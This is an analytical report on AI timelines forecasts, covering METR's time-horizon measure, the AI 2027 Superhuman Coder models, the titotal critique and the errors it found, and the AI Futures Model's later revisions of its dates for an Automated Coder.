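Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had to guess how far AI was from each of their ten steps because they had no scale for measuring the distance. In March 2025 METR published a scale for programming. The following month, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used it in *Timelines Forecast* to estimate when a leading AI company would have a Superhuman Coder. Their forecast accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario, and critics soon found that the forecast date depended heavily on the shape of one growth curve.

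### How METR measures a time horizon

METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in programming, and then tests AI systems on the same tasks. An AI usually succeeds at tasks that take a person less than a minute and fails more often as the tasks get longer, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates. The AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. Task length here means the time a person needs, which may be much longer than the AI takes.

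Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best systems of early 2025, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A system's 80% horizon is typically about a fifth of its 50% horizon. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months. From 2024 onward it doubled about every three and a half months, although few data points support the faster rate. Steady doubling makes a straight line on a logarithmic graph, and the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls such a line a great place for a forecast to start.

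One odd property of METR's measure is that it averages only the times of people who finished a task, so failed attempts don't count. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Eli Lifland, the host Daniel Filan, who then worked at METR, gave an extreme example. If only one person in 10,000 can do a task, and that person takes an hour, it counts as a one-hour task.

The people METR timed were not always experts, and they were new to the code they worked on. On problems in METR's own software, newcomers took 5 to 18 times longer than people who knew the code. An AI with a one-hour horizon may therefore save an experienced employee much less than an hour. METR's tasks also tend to come with clear instructions and automatic checks, which a lot of real work lacks.

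### From a 15-minute horizon to a date

Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, a part-time intern at METR, published two models. The simpler one, time horizon extension, continues METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for a Superhuman Coder. The table gives their medians, with 80% ranges in brackets. Task lengths are in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours.

| Parameter | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
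| Starting 80% horizon | 15 minutes, fixed | The same |
| Present doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | The same |
| Horizon required for a Superhuman Coder | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Chance that doublings get faster, stay the same or get slower | 45%, 45%, 10% | 40%, 50%, 10% |
| Change in each successive doubling, if any | 10%, fixed | The same |
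| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | The same |
| Speed-up of algorithmic research once the Superhuman Coder exists | 8.5x (2.5 to 40) | 5.5x (2 to 20) |
| Lead of companies' internal systems over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | The same |

The two forecasters differ by a factor of 80 on the required horizon. Lifland thought an AI able to do six-month projects in a real company could probably replace its programmers. He raised the figure to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people METR timed were slower than a company's best programmers. Jurkovic pointed out that those people scored a horizon of only about 90 minutes when METR graded them the way it grades AIs, so a much shorter horizon might be enough.

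For a single run of the case where doublings get faster, the midpoints of Lifland's ranges on a logarithmic scale give a doubling time of 4.7 months.

- Ten years is 20,000 working hours, or 80,000 times the starting horizon. Getting there takes 16.3 doublings.
- The first doubling takes 4.7 months and each later one takes 10% less time, so together they take 38.9 months.
- Making the AI fast and cheap enough adds 3.9 months, for a total of 42.8.
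- These are months at the 2024 pace of progress. AI speeds up algorithmic research by 1.1x at the start and 8.5x at the end, and the model treats algorithms as half of all progress. The 42.8 months of progress then take 22.4 calendar months.
- Internal systems are 1.2 months ahead of public ones, which leaves 21.2 months from the start of April 2025. The Superhuman Coder arrives in January 2027.

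If every doubling takes the same 4.7 months, the total is 81.1 months at the 2024 pace, and the forecast date is September 2028. Rerunning both cases without any speed-up from AI research shows how much each assumption contributes.

| | Each doubling 10% shorter | All doublings equal |
|---|---|---|
| With the speed-up from AI research | January 2027 | September 2028 |
| Without it | September 2028 | November 2031 |

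Either assumption alone brings the date forward by about three years, and both together bring it forward by almost five. AI speeds up research in the "exponential" runs too, so even those accelerate in calendar time. The forecasters later added a note to their table to clarify this.

### Why the shrinking doubling time dominates

Suppose the first doubling takes D months and each later one is shorter by a fraction d. The second then takes D(1 − d) months, the third takes D(1 − d)², and so on. This is a geometric series, so the total for n doublings is:

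**months for n doublings = D × (1 − (1 − d)^n) ÷ d**

As n grows, (1 − d)^n shrinks toward zero, so the total never exceeds D/d. If the first doubling takes six months and d is 0.1, the limit is 60 months.

| Doublings | Months if all take six months | Months if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 25 |
| 10 | 60 | 39 |
| 15 | 90 | 48 |
| 20 | 120 | 53 |
| 30 | 180 | 57 |
| Infinitely many | Never | 60 |

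The starting horizon and the required horizon affect the date only through the number of doublings between them. In a superexponential run, doublings after the first fifteen or so take hardly any time, so neither horizon matters much. Lifland's required horizon is 6.3 doublings above Jurkovic's. At the 2024 pace, that difference adds 30 months in an exponential run but only eight months in a superexponential one.

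A Reddit user tested the starting point by changing it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which made the AI of 2025 sixty billion times less capable on METR's scale. The most likely date for a Superhuman Coder stayed in 2026, and the median moved only to 2035. The change adds about 36 doublings, which take 14 years in an exponential run at the 2024 pace but eight months in a superexponential one. Halving d, which nobody had measured, from 10% to 5% delays the superexponential run more, by almost 15 months.

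With Lifland's central values, the time horizon becomes infinite in March 2029, even if AI doesn't help with research at all. A critic who entered 2030 into the formula got a complex number with a negative real part. Nearly half of the simulation runs were superexponential, and most of those gave early dates, so they largely determined the most likely year and strongly influenced the median.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends the formula against the nanosecond test. If doublings get faster because AI becomes more capable, a much less capable AI should have a much longer doubling time. A user who lowers the starting horizon should therefore shift the whole curve to later dates. On the published curve, a 15-nanosecond system would need about 17 years for its first doubling. This answer is coherent, but it means a user can't get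 a sensible result by changing only the starting horizon. It also leaves the date just as insensitive to the required horizon, the input on which Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed most.

### The case for a superexponential curve

The most detailed criticism of the forecast came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. In it, titotal mainly argued that the evidence for this curve was weak.

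Lifland and Jurkovic had cited the faster doubling since 2024. titotal argued that this speed-up could equally be noise, a one-off gain from training AI on longer tasks, or a new, faster exponential. Another critic, Peter Johnson, added that the model already included AI's help with research, which could alone explain the speed-up, so using the same data to justify a second source of acceleration would count the evidence twice. Lifland answered correctly that the two effects were separate, but a few data points aren't enough to distinguish them.

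The forecasters had also argued in a footnote that companies were releasing new systems sooner after training them. titotal showed that this weakened their case, because if older systems waited longer for release, the recent rise in the time horizons of public systems exaggerates how fast the underlying technology improved. Lifland withdrew the argument.

The main conceptual argument was that long tasks have more in common than short ones. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require many separate pieces of knowledge, while going from one-year to two-year tasks mostly requires better planning and error correction, which help with nearly everything. But titotal doubted that this held for AI, because there are far more examples of short tasks to learn from. An amateur with tutorials might manage a week's job, but a year's job usually needs someone with years of experience.

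titotal also asked what would cause the improvement near the end of the curve. At the published values, the horizon grows from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. Chips, data and staff would barely change in that time, and AI's help with research belongs to another part of the model.

In its reply, the AI Futures Project accepted that its original reasoning was underdeveloped, but became more confident that growth would be superexponential. Its strongest argument, which METR had also made, is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computation, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. The original forecast had mentioned this only in a footnote, with doubts about whether METR's definition allowed an infinite horizon.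 By August 2026, Lifland put the probability of superexponential growth at 90%, up from 45%.

The forecast depends on when the curve bends upward, but this argument only addresses where it ends up. A trend that stayed exponential up to ten-year tasks and then shot upward would also fit the argument, yet it would give the same date for Lifland's Superhuman Coder as a purely exponential trend. Lifland thinks such a sudden change is unlikely. But when the AXRP interviewer asked him why the curve should reach infinity around 2027 rather than 2053, he said the difficulty of setting its shape was perhaps the method's biggest limitation.

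He had tried to set it by estimating how hard various jumps were, without first working out what his estimates implied. Comparing the jump from one to four hours with the jump from one to four weeks implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last, while comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied 30%. By his own estimates, the published curve bends too early and not sharply enough later.

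The historical data do not determine the curve's shape either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's eleven data points, and both fit almost equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible reason for trusting some data over others. Five reached Lifland's ten-year threshold, in mid-2026, late 2026, mid-2029, mid-2031 and 2035, and the sixth never did. The AI Futures Project liked this exercise and said it would have suited its own blog.

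### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland gave more weight to the other model, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks on which METR had scored both people and AI. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would reach a score of 1.5, roughly what the best human could achieve in eight hours per task. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how long each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied separate estimates.

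| Gap after RE-Bench, in months | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no automatic tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The AI company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
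| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The model also includes the time to reach the RE-Bench score and the speed-up from AI research, and its median dates were 2028, 2027 and 2032, respectively. The largest disagreement was over work without automatic feedback. FutureSearch noted that AI agents on RE-Bench had checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked it about three times. Agents that depend so much on a score may do far worse on tasks that don't provide one.

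The shape of the growth curve matters less in this model, because the horizon only has to reach about a month and the other gaps are fixed amounts of time. But titotal thought the model was worse overall, because its extra parts had little evidence behind them.

RE-Bench was the clearest example. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, with an upper limit of about 2.0 that they chose themselves, and the curve reached 1.5 during 2026. When titotal instead estimated the limit from the data, the curve levelled off near the best existing score, about 0.6.

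The simulation used date ranges that the forecasters entered, not the fitted date. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. titotal first wrote that the forecasters had left these ranges out of their write-up, but retracted this after learning that they were in a table.

Lifland defended both decisions. A limit of 0.6 made no sense because people had already scored well above it. He also thought the fitted curve left out too much uncertainty, which is a fair reason to override it. But if both the curve's limit and the final range come from judgement, the historical scores contribute very little, and a graph of them makes the forecast look more empirical than it is. The AI Futures Project later agreed that the RE-Bench part had little purpose and blamed time pressure for its inclusion.

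### What the errors were worth

The most consequential mistake was in the model's calculation of how much AI speeds up research. titotal found it by running the model backward, which implied that research in 2022 had moved at only about 0.6 times the 2024 pace. But Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster since 2022.

Lifland meant the speed that AI adds to research to grow by a constant factor, from 0.1 at the start to 7.5 for a Superhuman Coder. The code instead applied the constant factor to the whole multiplier, which grew from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway through a run, research was therefore going 3.06 times as fast as without AI, rather than the intended 1.87. Correcting this moved the forecast from January to June 2027 in the central superexponential run and from September 2028 to July 2029 in the exponential run. It moved the median of the full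 simulation by nine months.

The correction also made the superexponential curve fit past horizons better. The AI Futures Project attributed much of the improvement to luck, because nobody had checked the model against past data before publication.

Lifland had already made other changes in May 2025, mostly in response to Johnson. The most important one accounted for research getting harder as it progresses, using the same rule as Davidson's model. It delayed the time horizon model's median by 13 months. Lifland also made superexponential growth start later in many runs, because he found the argument for it stronger at long horizons. titotal thought this made the curve even harder to justify.

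| Version, with Lifland's inputs | Time horizon extension: most likely year | Time horizon extension: median | Benchmarks and gaps: most likely year | Benchmarks and gaps: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2026 | August 2027 | 2027 | December 2028 |
| May 2025 | 2027 | February 2029 | 2027 or 2028 | March 2030 |
| With the research speed-up also corrected | – | November 2029 | – | – |

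Together, the changes cut the time horizon model's estimated probability of a Superhuman Coder arriving by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each and later replaced both models.

A widely shared graph also contained errors. It showed METR's data with a rising curve that readers took for the model's prediction, but Lifland had drawn the curve separately as a simplified illustration. The caption said each doubling was 15% easier, while the model used 10%. A coding error made the curve rise too steeply in 2025, and the original version plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15.

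Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander had pointed to new results near this curve as early support for their forecast. The AI Futures Project apologised for the graph, but noted that the actual model predicted shorter horizons for 2025, so the same results would have looked even better against it. It also accepted that the results were mainly evidence of a fast doubling time, not of a superexponential curve.

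### Is the "least bad" model good enough?

titotal wanted a model to have either a strong theoretical basis or a record of matching data before anyone made life decisions based on it, and thought this one had neither. titotal offered no alternative forecast and instead recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty about AI.

Lifland replied that his was the "least bad" timelines model available. He argued that people have to act on some view of the future, whether or not they put numbers on it. Someone who starts law school without thinking about AI is implicitly betting that it won't soon transform the profession. Even people with "extreme uncertainty" need numbers, because spreading the chance of human-level AI evenly over the next thousand years leads to very different plans from taking AI companies' predictions seriously. Publishing a model also lets critics correct it,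 as titotal and Johnson had done.

One commenter objected that being better than the alternatives doesn't make a model good. Both points seem right. Lifland's argument is a good reason to publish a rough model and to take a Superhuman Coder by 2027 seriously as a possibility. But it gives little reason to trust the median, because correcting mistakes moved it by more than two years within months. Lifland agreed that the model's many freely chosen parameters were a reason to distrust the forecast. In December 2025 he and his colleagues added a disclaimer that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

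His all-things-considered median in April 2025 was 2030, later than either model's, because he expected factors outside the models to cause delays more often than speed-ups. FutureSearch moved its median from 2032 to 2033. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* lists FutureSearch's reasons, which include government intervention, trouble at the leading companies, and the chance that those companies would not make a Superhuman Coder their priority.

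### The scenario's year, the modes and the medians

In the scenario, the Superhuman Coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. The models did not produce either date. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2027 when the team began writing in 2024. By publication his median had moved to 2028, partly because of the modelling, but changing the year would have meant rewriting much of the story. Lifland told AXRP that the timelines models came late in the project and mainly explained the team's reasoning.

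The team kept 2027 because it was still roughly their mode, the single most likely year, as they stated in a footnote quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*. The mode can come well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. In Lifland's first time horizon model, the most likely year for a Superhuman Coder was 2026, though the model gave less than a 50% chance of one by the end of that year.

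According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and others later overstated how far the group had pushed back its forecast, because they compared its old mode with a date that the new model gave at median parameters. Some outlets also attributed Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo, because the new model's website displayed Lifland's parameters by default.

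### How closely events have followed the scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened. For each figure, they calculated how fast progress had been relative to the prediction. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July, with more data, they revised it to about 75%.

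The accuracy of the individual predictions varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Each estimate stretches the whole timeline by a single factor, but growth in computing and research staff may slow before AI can do much of the research. When Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for such a slowdown, the rise at the 65% pace ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

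The overall grade depends on the averaging method. They gave each category of prediction equal weight, which produced grades between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They considered that a worse indicator, but the choice of method affects the grade as much as the new data from between February and July.

Some of the grades also rest on judgement. The speed-up from AI research was behind schedule mainly because the two had lowered their estimate of how large it had been in early 2025. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times the pace of the incorrect curve in the published graph. The grade for time horizons, the forecast's central measure, therefore depends on whether the model run or the published curve counts as the prediction.

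The grades provide little evidence about who was right on the superexponential curve. In 2025 the competing curves were still close together, and in the scenario AI does not transform research until 2027. METR's tasks may not be able to distinguish between the curves later either, because by the time of Lifland's interview with AXRP, the best systems had a 50% horizon of about 14 hours and METR was running out of tasks long enough to measure them.

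## The AI Futures Model: many parameters and three ways to set the threshold

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both of its AI 2027 timelines models with one simulation, the AI Futures Model. It still starts from METR's time horizons, but it also simulates how a leading AI company turns staff and computers into better AI. This requires many more inputs, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters.

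In each small step of the simulation, people and AI systems do research that makes the company's software more efficient, while the company's supply of chips grows. Better software and more chips both raise effective compute, which determines how much of the research AI can do in the next step. The equations stay the same, but the AI Futures Project divides the simulation into three stages: automating coding, automating the judgement that researchers need, and self-improvement once AI has replaced the researchers.

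### Automating coding

The coding stage ends when an Automated Coder (AC) arrives. To count as an AC, AI working alone on 5% of the company's computers must get as much coding done as all the company's programmers would without AI.

The builders then had to work out how much effective compute such an AI requires. In the December version they used time horizons. Brendan Halstead, one of the builders, explained the method in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025):

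- Run the simulation with people doing all the research. This gives the effective compute behind each point on METR's graph, so the time horizon becomes a function of effective compute instead of the date.
- Extend that trend until it reaches the horizon the forecaster requires for AC. The effective compute at that point is the threshold.
- Draw an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute. The curve has to fit the forecaster's estimate of how much AI helps programmers today, and it has to reach 100% at the threshold.
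- Run the simulation again with AI doing its share of the work. AC arrives when effective compute crosses the threshold.

Time horizons have no other role in the model. AC arrives later if chip production slows, because effective compute takes longer to reach the threshold, and sooner if AI speeds up research.

### From more code to faster research

Thomas Kwa of METR, who later wrote the simpler model, summarised the AI Futures Model's equations in the same discussion after talking to its builders. The equations link coding to better software in four steps.

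The model first combines the coding labour of people and AI. Coding consists of many tasks, and extra work on one task makes up only slightly for a shortage on another. If AI did half the tasks at no cost and people moved to the other half, the company would have 2.8 times as much coding labour. This would rise to 32 times as much if AI did 90% of the tasks.

The model then takes roughly the square root of that figure, because a hundred programmers working in parallel achieve much less than one programmer working a hundred times faster.

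Programmers also need computers to run their experiments, so the third step combines the two:

**experiment throughput = (α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

L is the square root of coding labour, and C is the computation available for experiments, adjusted for diminishing returns. α sets their relative weights. The median value of ρ is −0.155. Because this value is negative, neither input can fully replace the other, and even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only by a limited factor.

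The last step multiplies throughput by research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and converts the result into more efficient software:

**research effort = research taste × experiment throughput**

Software efficiency then grows by Davidson's law of research, with a parameter β in place of his 1/r.

The forecasters' 90% range for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour is 2x to 201x. The table uses 20x, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, and holds computers and taste constant.

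| Coding labour, compared with no AI | After the square root | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8x | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| 10x | 3.2x | 1.5x |
| 32x | 5.7x | 1.8x |
| 1,000x | 32x | 2.9x |

The builders' median estimate for coding labour in late 2025 was 1.8x. Lifland's median parameters gave a research speed-up of 1.1x for that time, which matches the first row. In the median case, AC arrives at about 32x, so an AI that could replace every programmer would not double the pace of research through coding alone. The effect was much larger in the AI 2027 models, where Lifland's Superhuman Coder made algorithmic research 8.5 times faster.

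### Research taste and self-improvement

Further acceleration has to come mostly from research taste, measured as the value a researcher gets from each experiment relative to the median human researcher (1x). Lifland's median estimate for a researcher at the 99.9th percentile is 3.7x.

AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own. The company's taste is the average across the remaining researchers and the AIs. This average rises slowly while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, then faster once everyone relies on AI. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which must match the taste of a staff whose researchers are all as good as the best one, using 1% of the company's computers.

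A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* objected that researchers acquire taste by running experiments, and that it goes out of date as the field moves on. On this view, taste is not a general ability that grows just by adding computation. If so, a shortage of computers would hold back taste as well as experiments, and the model would overestimate the speed of this stage.

After SAR, the speed of self-improvement depends on whether taste improves faster than research gets harder, and at Lifland's median parameters it does not. By the time AI's taste has doubled, the same percentage gain in efficiency takes 2.4 times as much research effort. Doubled taste offsets only part of that increase, so the next doubling takes about 20% longer than the last.

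These parameters are very uncertain. In 38% of the simulations, taste alone is enough to make each doubling faster than the one before. Growing supplies of chips also help, so progress can accelerate even when taste alone is not enough. The time from SAR to superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best people at almost all mental work, ranges from months to many years. Kokotajlo trusted this part of the model less than its dates for AC.

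A late AC also makes the next stages slower. With one set of inputs, AC arrived in January 2040 and superintelligence took another four years and two months, mainly because computing power was growing more slowly by then. Kokotajlo was not sure this was right, because a company that reached AC late would already have a huge stock of computers, which might make the later stages very fast.

### Which inputs rest on data

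The best-supported inputs describe the present or the recent past, while most of the guesses are about AI far more capable than any tested so far.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Present doubling time of the time horizon | METR's tests, with judgement about which period to use |
| How quickly automated work gets cheaper | Epoch AI's data on past falls in cost |
| How quickly AI's taste improves | How fast AI passed through the human range on other measures |
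| Future growth in computing and staff | A projection |
| Horizon required for AC | Judgement: 3 years for Kokotajlo and 125 years for Lifland in December 2025 |
| Whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last | Judgement, informed by theory |
| Speed-up from unlimited coding labour | Judgement, with a range from 2x to 201x |

Even the better-supported inputs rely on extrapolation. Data on how fast AI overtook people at other skills are useful for forecasting research taste only if taste resembles those skills.

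### Why the date moved by five years

With Lifland's median parameters, the new model gave a date of December 2031 for a Superhuman Coder, the milestone used in the AI 2027 models. The original time horizon model had given January 2027, assuming that each doubling of the horizon was easier than the last. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference.

| What changed | Approximate delay |
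|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the Superhuman Coder arrives | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon trend | 1 year |
| Computing power and research staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computers as well as people | 1 year |

The two-year delay has several causes. The old model left out the growing difficulty of research, so if AI doubled the research effort, progress would stay twice as fast forever. It also overestimated the help from AI in the years before the Superhuman Coder. About half of that overestimate came from the coding error that titotal found, and the rest from an optimistic choice of formula.

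Lifland had already corrected for the difficulty of research and the coding error during 2025. The five-year comparison starts from the uncorrected version, so it overstates how much the forecast changed in December. It also compares the new model with the faster of the old model's two cases. The slower case gave September 2028, which makes the difference just over three years.

New evidence explains little of the shift. The AI Futures Project attributes about 0.6 years of it to 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland's earlier parameters implied. That figure doesn't account for the strong 50% time horizon result from Claude Opus 4.5, which was then new. The group acknowledged that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new data had.

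One reason to doubt the ranges that such models produce is that a model may lack a relevant input. The old model had no input for the scarcity of computers for experiments, so nobody running it in April 2025 could have found the effect of that scarcity by widening a distribution. The new model gave only a 9% chance of a Superhuman Coder by the old model's median date.

The new equations are also open to dispute. They tie the time horizon to effective compute, so the trend slows when investment does. One commenter argued that a straight-line trend over time would have predicted progress in computer chips better than one based on investment. Another cited a study of 62 technologies in which costs followed cumulative production slightly better than time. Trends based on time and on investment are hard to tell apart while investment grows steadily, but they give different dates if it slows.

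### How far one parameter moves the date

The most influential input for AC is the "doubling difficulty growth factor". If it is 1, every doubling of the time horizon requires the same increase in effective compute. If it is 0.9, each doubling requires an increase 10% smaller than the last, which produces the superexponential curve that titotal had criticised in the AI 2027 model.

METR reports that this number can move AC from 2028 to 2049. The effect is smaller with Kokotajlo's parameters, where changing his curve to a pure exponential moves AC from about 2029 to 2034. If the horizon also doubles every four months, as it has since companies began relying heavily on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), AC moves back to 2030.

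One of the builders ran a test on the model's website that shows how these inputs can stand in for one another:

| Setting | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| Each doubling only 1% easier than the last | January 2040 |
| Present doubling time of 9.5 months | December 2039 |
| Longest horizon requirement the website allows, with each doubling 5% easier | July 2038 |

Raising the horizon requirement to its maximum could not by itself delay AC to 2040, because the last doublings on a superexponential curve take so little time.

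A forecaster who changes the curve should arguably change the requirement too. A commenter pointed out that the main arguments for superexponential growth concern how METR's measure responds to better AI. They don't show that AI will improve faster, or that less capable AI could replace programmers. If the measure curves upward, a three-year horizon may indicate a less capable system than it would on a straight line. Lifland replied that a very long horizon would be direct evidence that an AI could replace programmers. That is convincing for an AI that beats people at tasks of any length, but less so for one that has just reached three years. Kokotajlo had made a related point when he doubted whether his requirement should stay at three years after a switch to the exponential curve.

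### The revisions of April and August 2026

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, this time mainly because of new data. A new version of METR's tests showed a faster trend, and new systems such as Claude Opus 4.6 had continued it. Both forecasters had used a doubling time of 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened his to 4 months, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change is harder to check because he had no measurement of what an AI with a one-year horizon could do.

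The group had other evidence that coding tools were becoming more useful. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year in early February, nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies also kept predicting that AI would soon automate their work. The group gave these predictions only a little weight, since many other researchers expected automation to take longer.

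In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed the model itself, adding two ways to set the AC threshold, one based on coding uplift and one on revenue. They had come to think time horizons were too weak a basis for the threshold, because nobody knew which horizon to require or how the trend would change.

They also corrected two errors that had made the forecast progress too fast. Earlier versions treated the current pace of progress as the pace people would achieve without AI. That was nearly true while AI helped very little, but as its help grew, the model counted part of that help twice. Earlier versions also applied each software improvement immediately, when in practice a company has to train a new system first. Including the training time made very fast self-improvement less likely.

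The table shows the forecasters' median dates for AC, after their own adjustments to the model's output.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | mid-2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The ranges around the August medians differ even more than the medians do. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives 90th percentiles of April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. Their 10th percentiles are all in the first half of 2027.

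### The uplift model by hand

The three-parameter uplift model from the start of this report is a simplified version of the August method. With the gain from AI assistance defined as the uplift minus one, its rule is:

**months to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))**

The table starts from mid-August 2026. Its first row uses Kokotajlo's medians, and the others change his inputs.

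| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Doublings | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 1.04x | 3.5 months | 20x | 8.9 | 31 | March 2029 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The threshold matters much less here than with time horizons. The full model's median uplift at AC is 32x, and using that as the threshold instead of 20x adds less than four months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's horizon requirements of 1 year and 125 years are seven doublings apart. On an exponential trend with a doubling time of 4.5 months, moving from the lower requirement to the higher one would add more than two and a half years.

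The present uplift is the weak point because sources disagree widely about it. The figure of 1.04x comes from the low end of a METR study that found speed-ups of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought these figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. At the other extreme, Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in an internal survey in April 2026. Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between these sources.

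The doubling time depends on the same staff surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's newest system at the time, was well ahead of the company's long-term trend. The forecasters therefore treated it as if it had appeared later, when the trend would have reached its level, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised this to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the gain was growing more slowly.

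If staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the error cancels out and the doubling time is still correct. But if the true uplift at Anthropic were 1.04x, a reported 4x would overstate the gain 75-fold, and an error that large is unlikely to have stayed constant while the tools became popular. A forecaster who enters 1.04x therefore has little reason to trust either doubling time, and April 2030 is a less cautious limit than it appears.

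### Three anchors in one simulation

The full model uses the same information in a more complicated way. Its account of how AI takes over coding depends on today's uplift, the shape of the automation curve, and the AC threshold, which is the capability level at which AC arrives. With the uplift anchor, the forecaster enters today's uplift and its doubling time, and the model calculates the threshold from them. With the time horizon anchor, the threshold is the level at which the horizon trend reaches the time horizon the forecaster requires for AC.

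The revenue anchor relates the leading AI company's revenue to its scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the best systems were gaining about 15 points a year. The forecaster guesses how much the company will earn when it first has an AC, then finds the score that corresponds to that revenue. The three forecasters expected growth to slow, so they used median growth rates of 5x to 7x a year instead of the recent 10x. Revenue can rise for reasons unrelated to capability, such as when a company uses more of its chips to serve customers.

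Each forecaster weighted the three anchors, giving uplift the most weight, and the model combined them. For Kokotajlo, all three produced nearly the same date. He had guessed the inputs without calculating what they implied, so the agreement made him somewhat more confident. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls it a "somewhat encouraging sign".

It deserves some weight because METR's tests, staff surveys and company accounts are different kinds of measurement with different flaws. For instance, if METR's tasks were unlike real programming, that would not inflate Anthropic's revenue.

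But the three dates are far from independent. Each anchor sets only the threshold, and the same simulation determines how fast effective compute reaches it. If the model overestimates future chip supplies, all three dates will be too early. The evidence also overlaps, since the same coding agents raised the time horizon, won praise in staff surveys and attracted paying customers.

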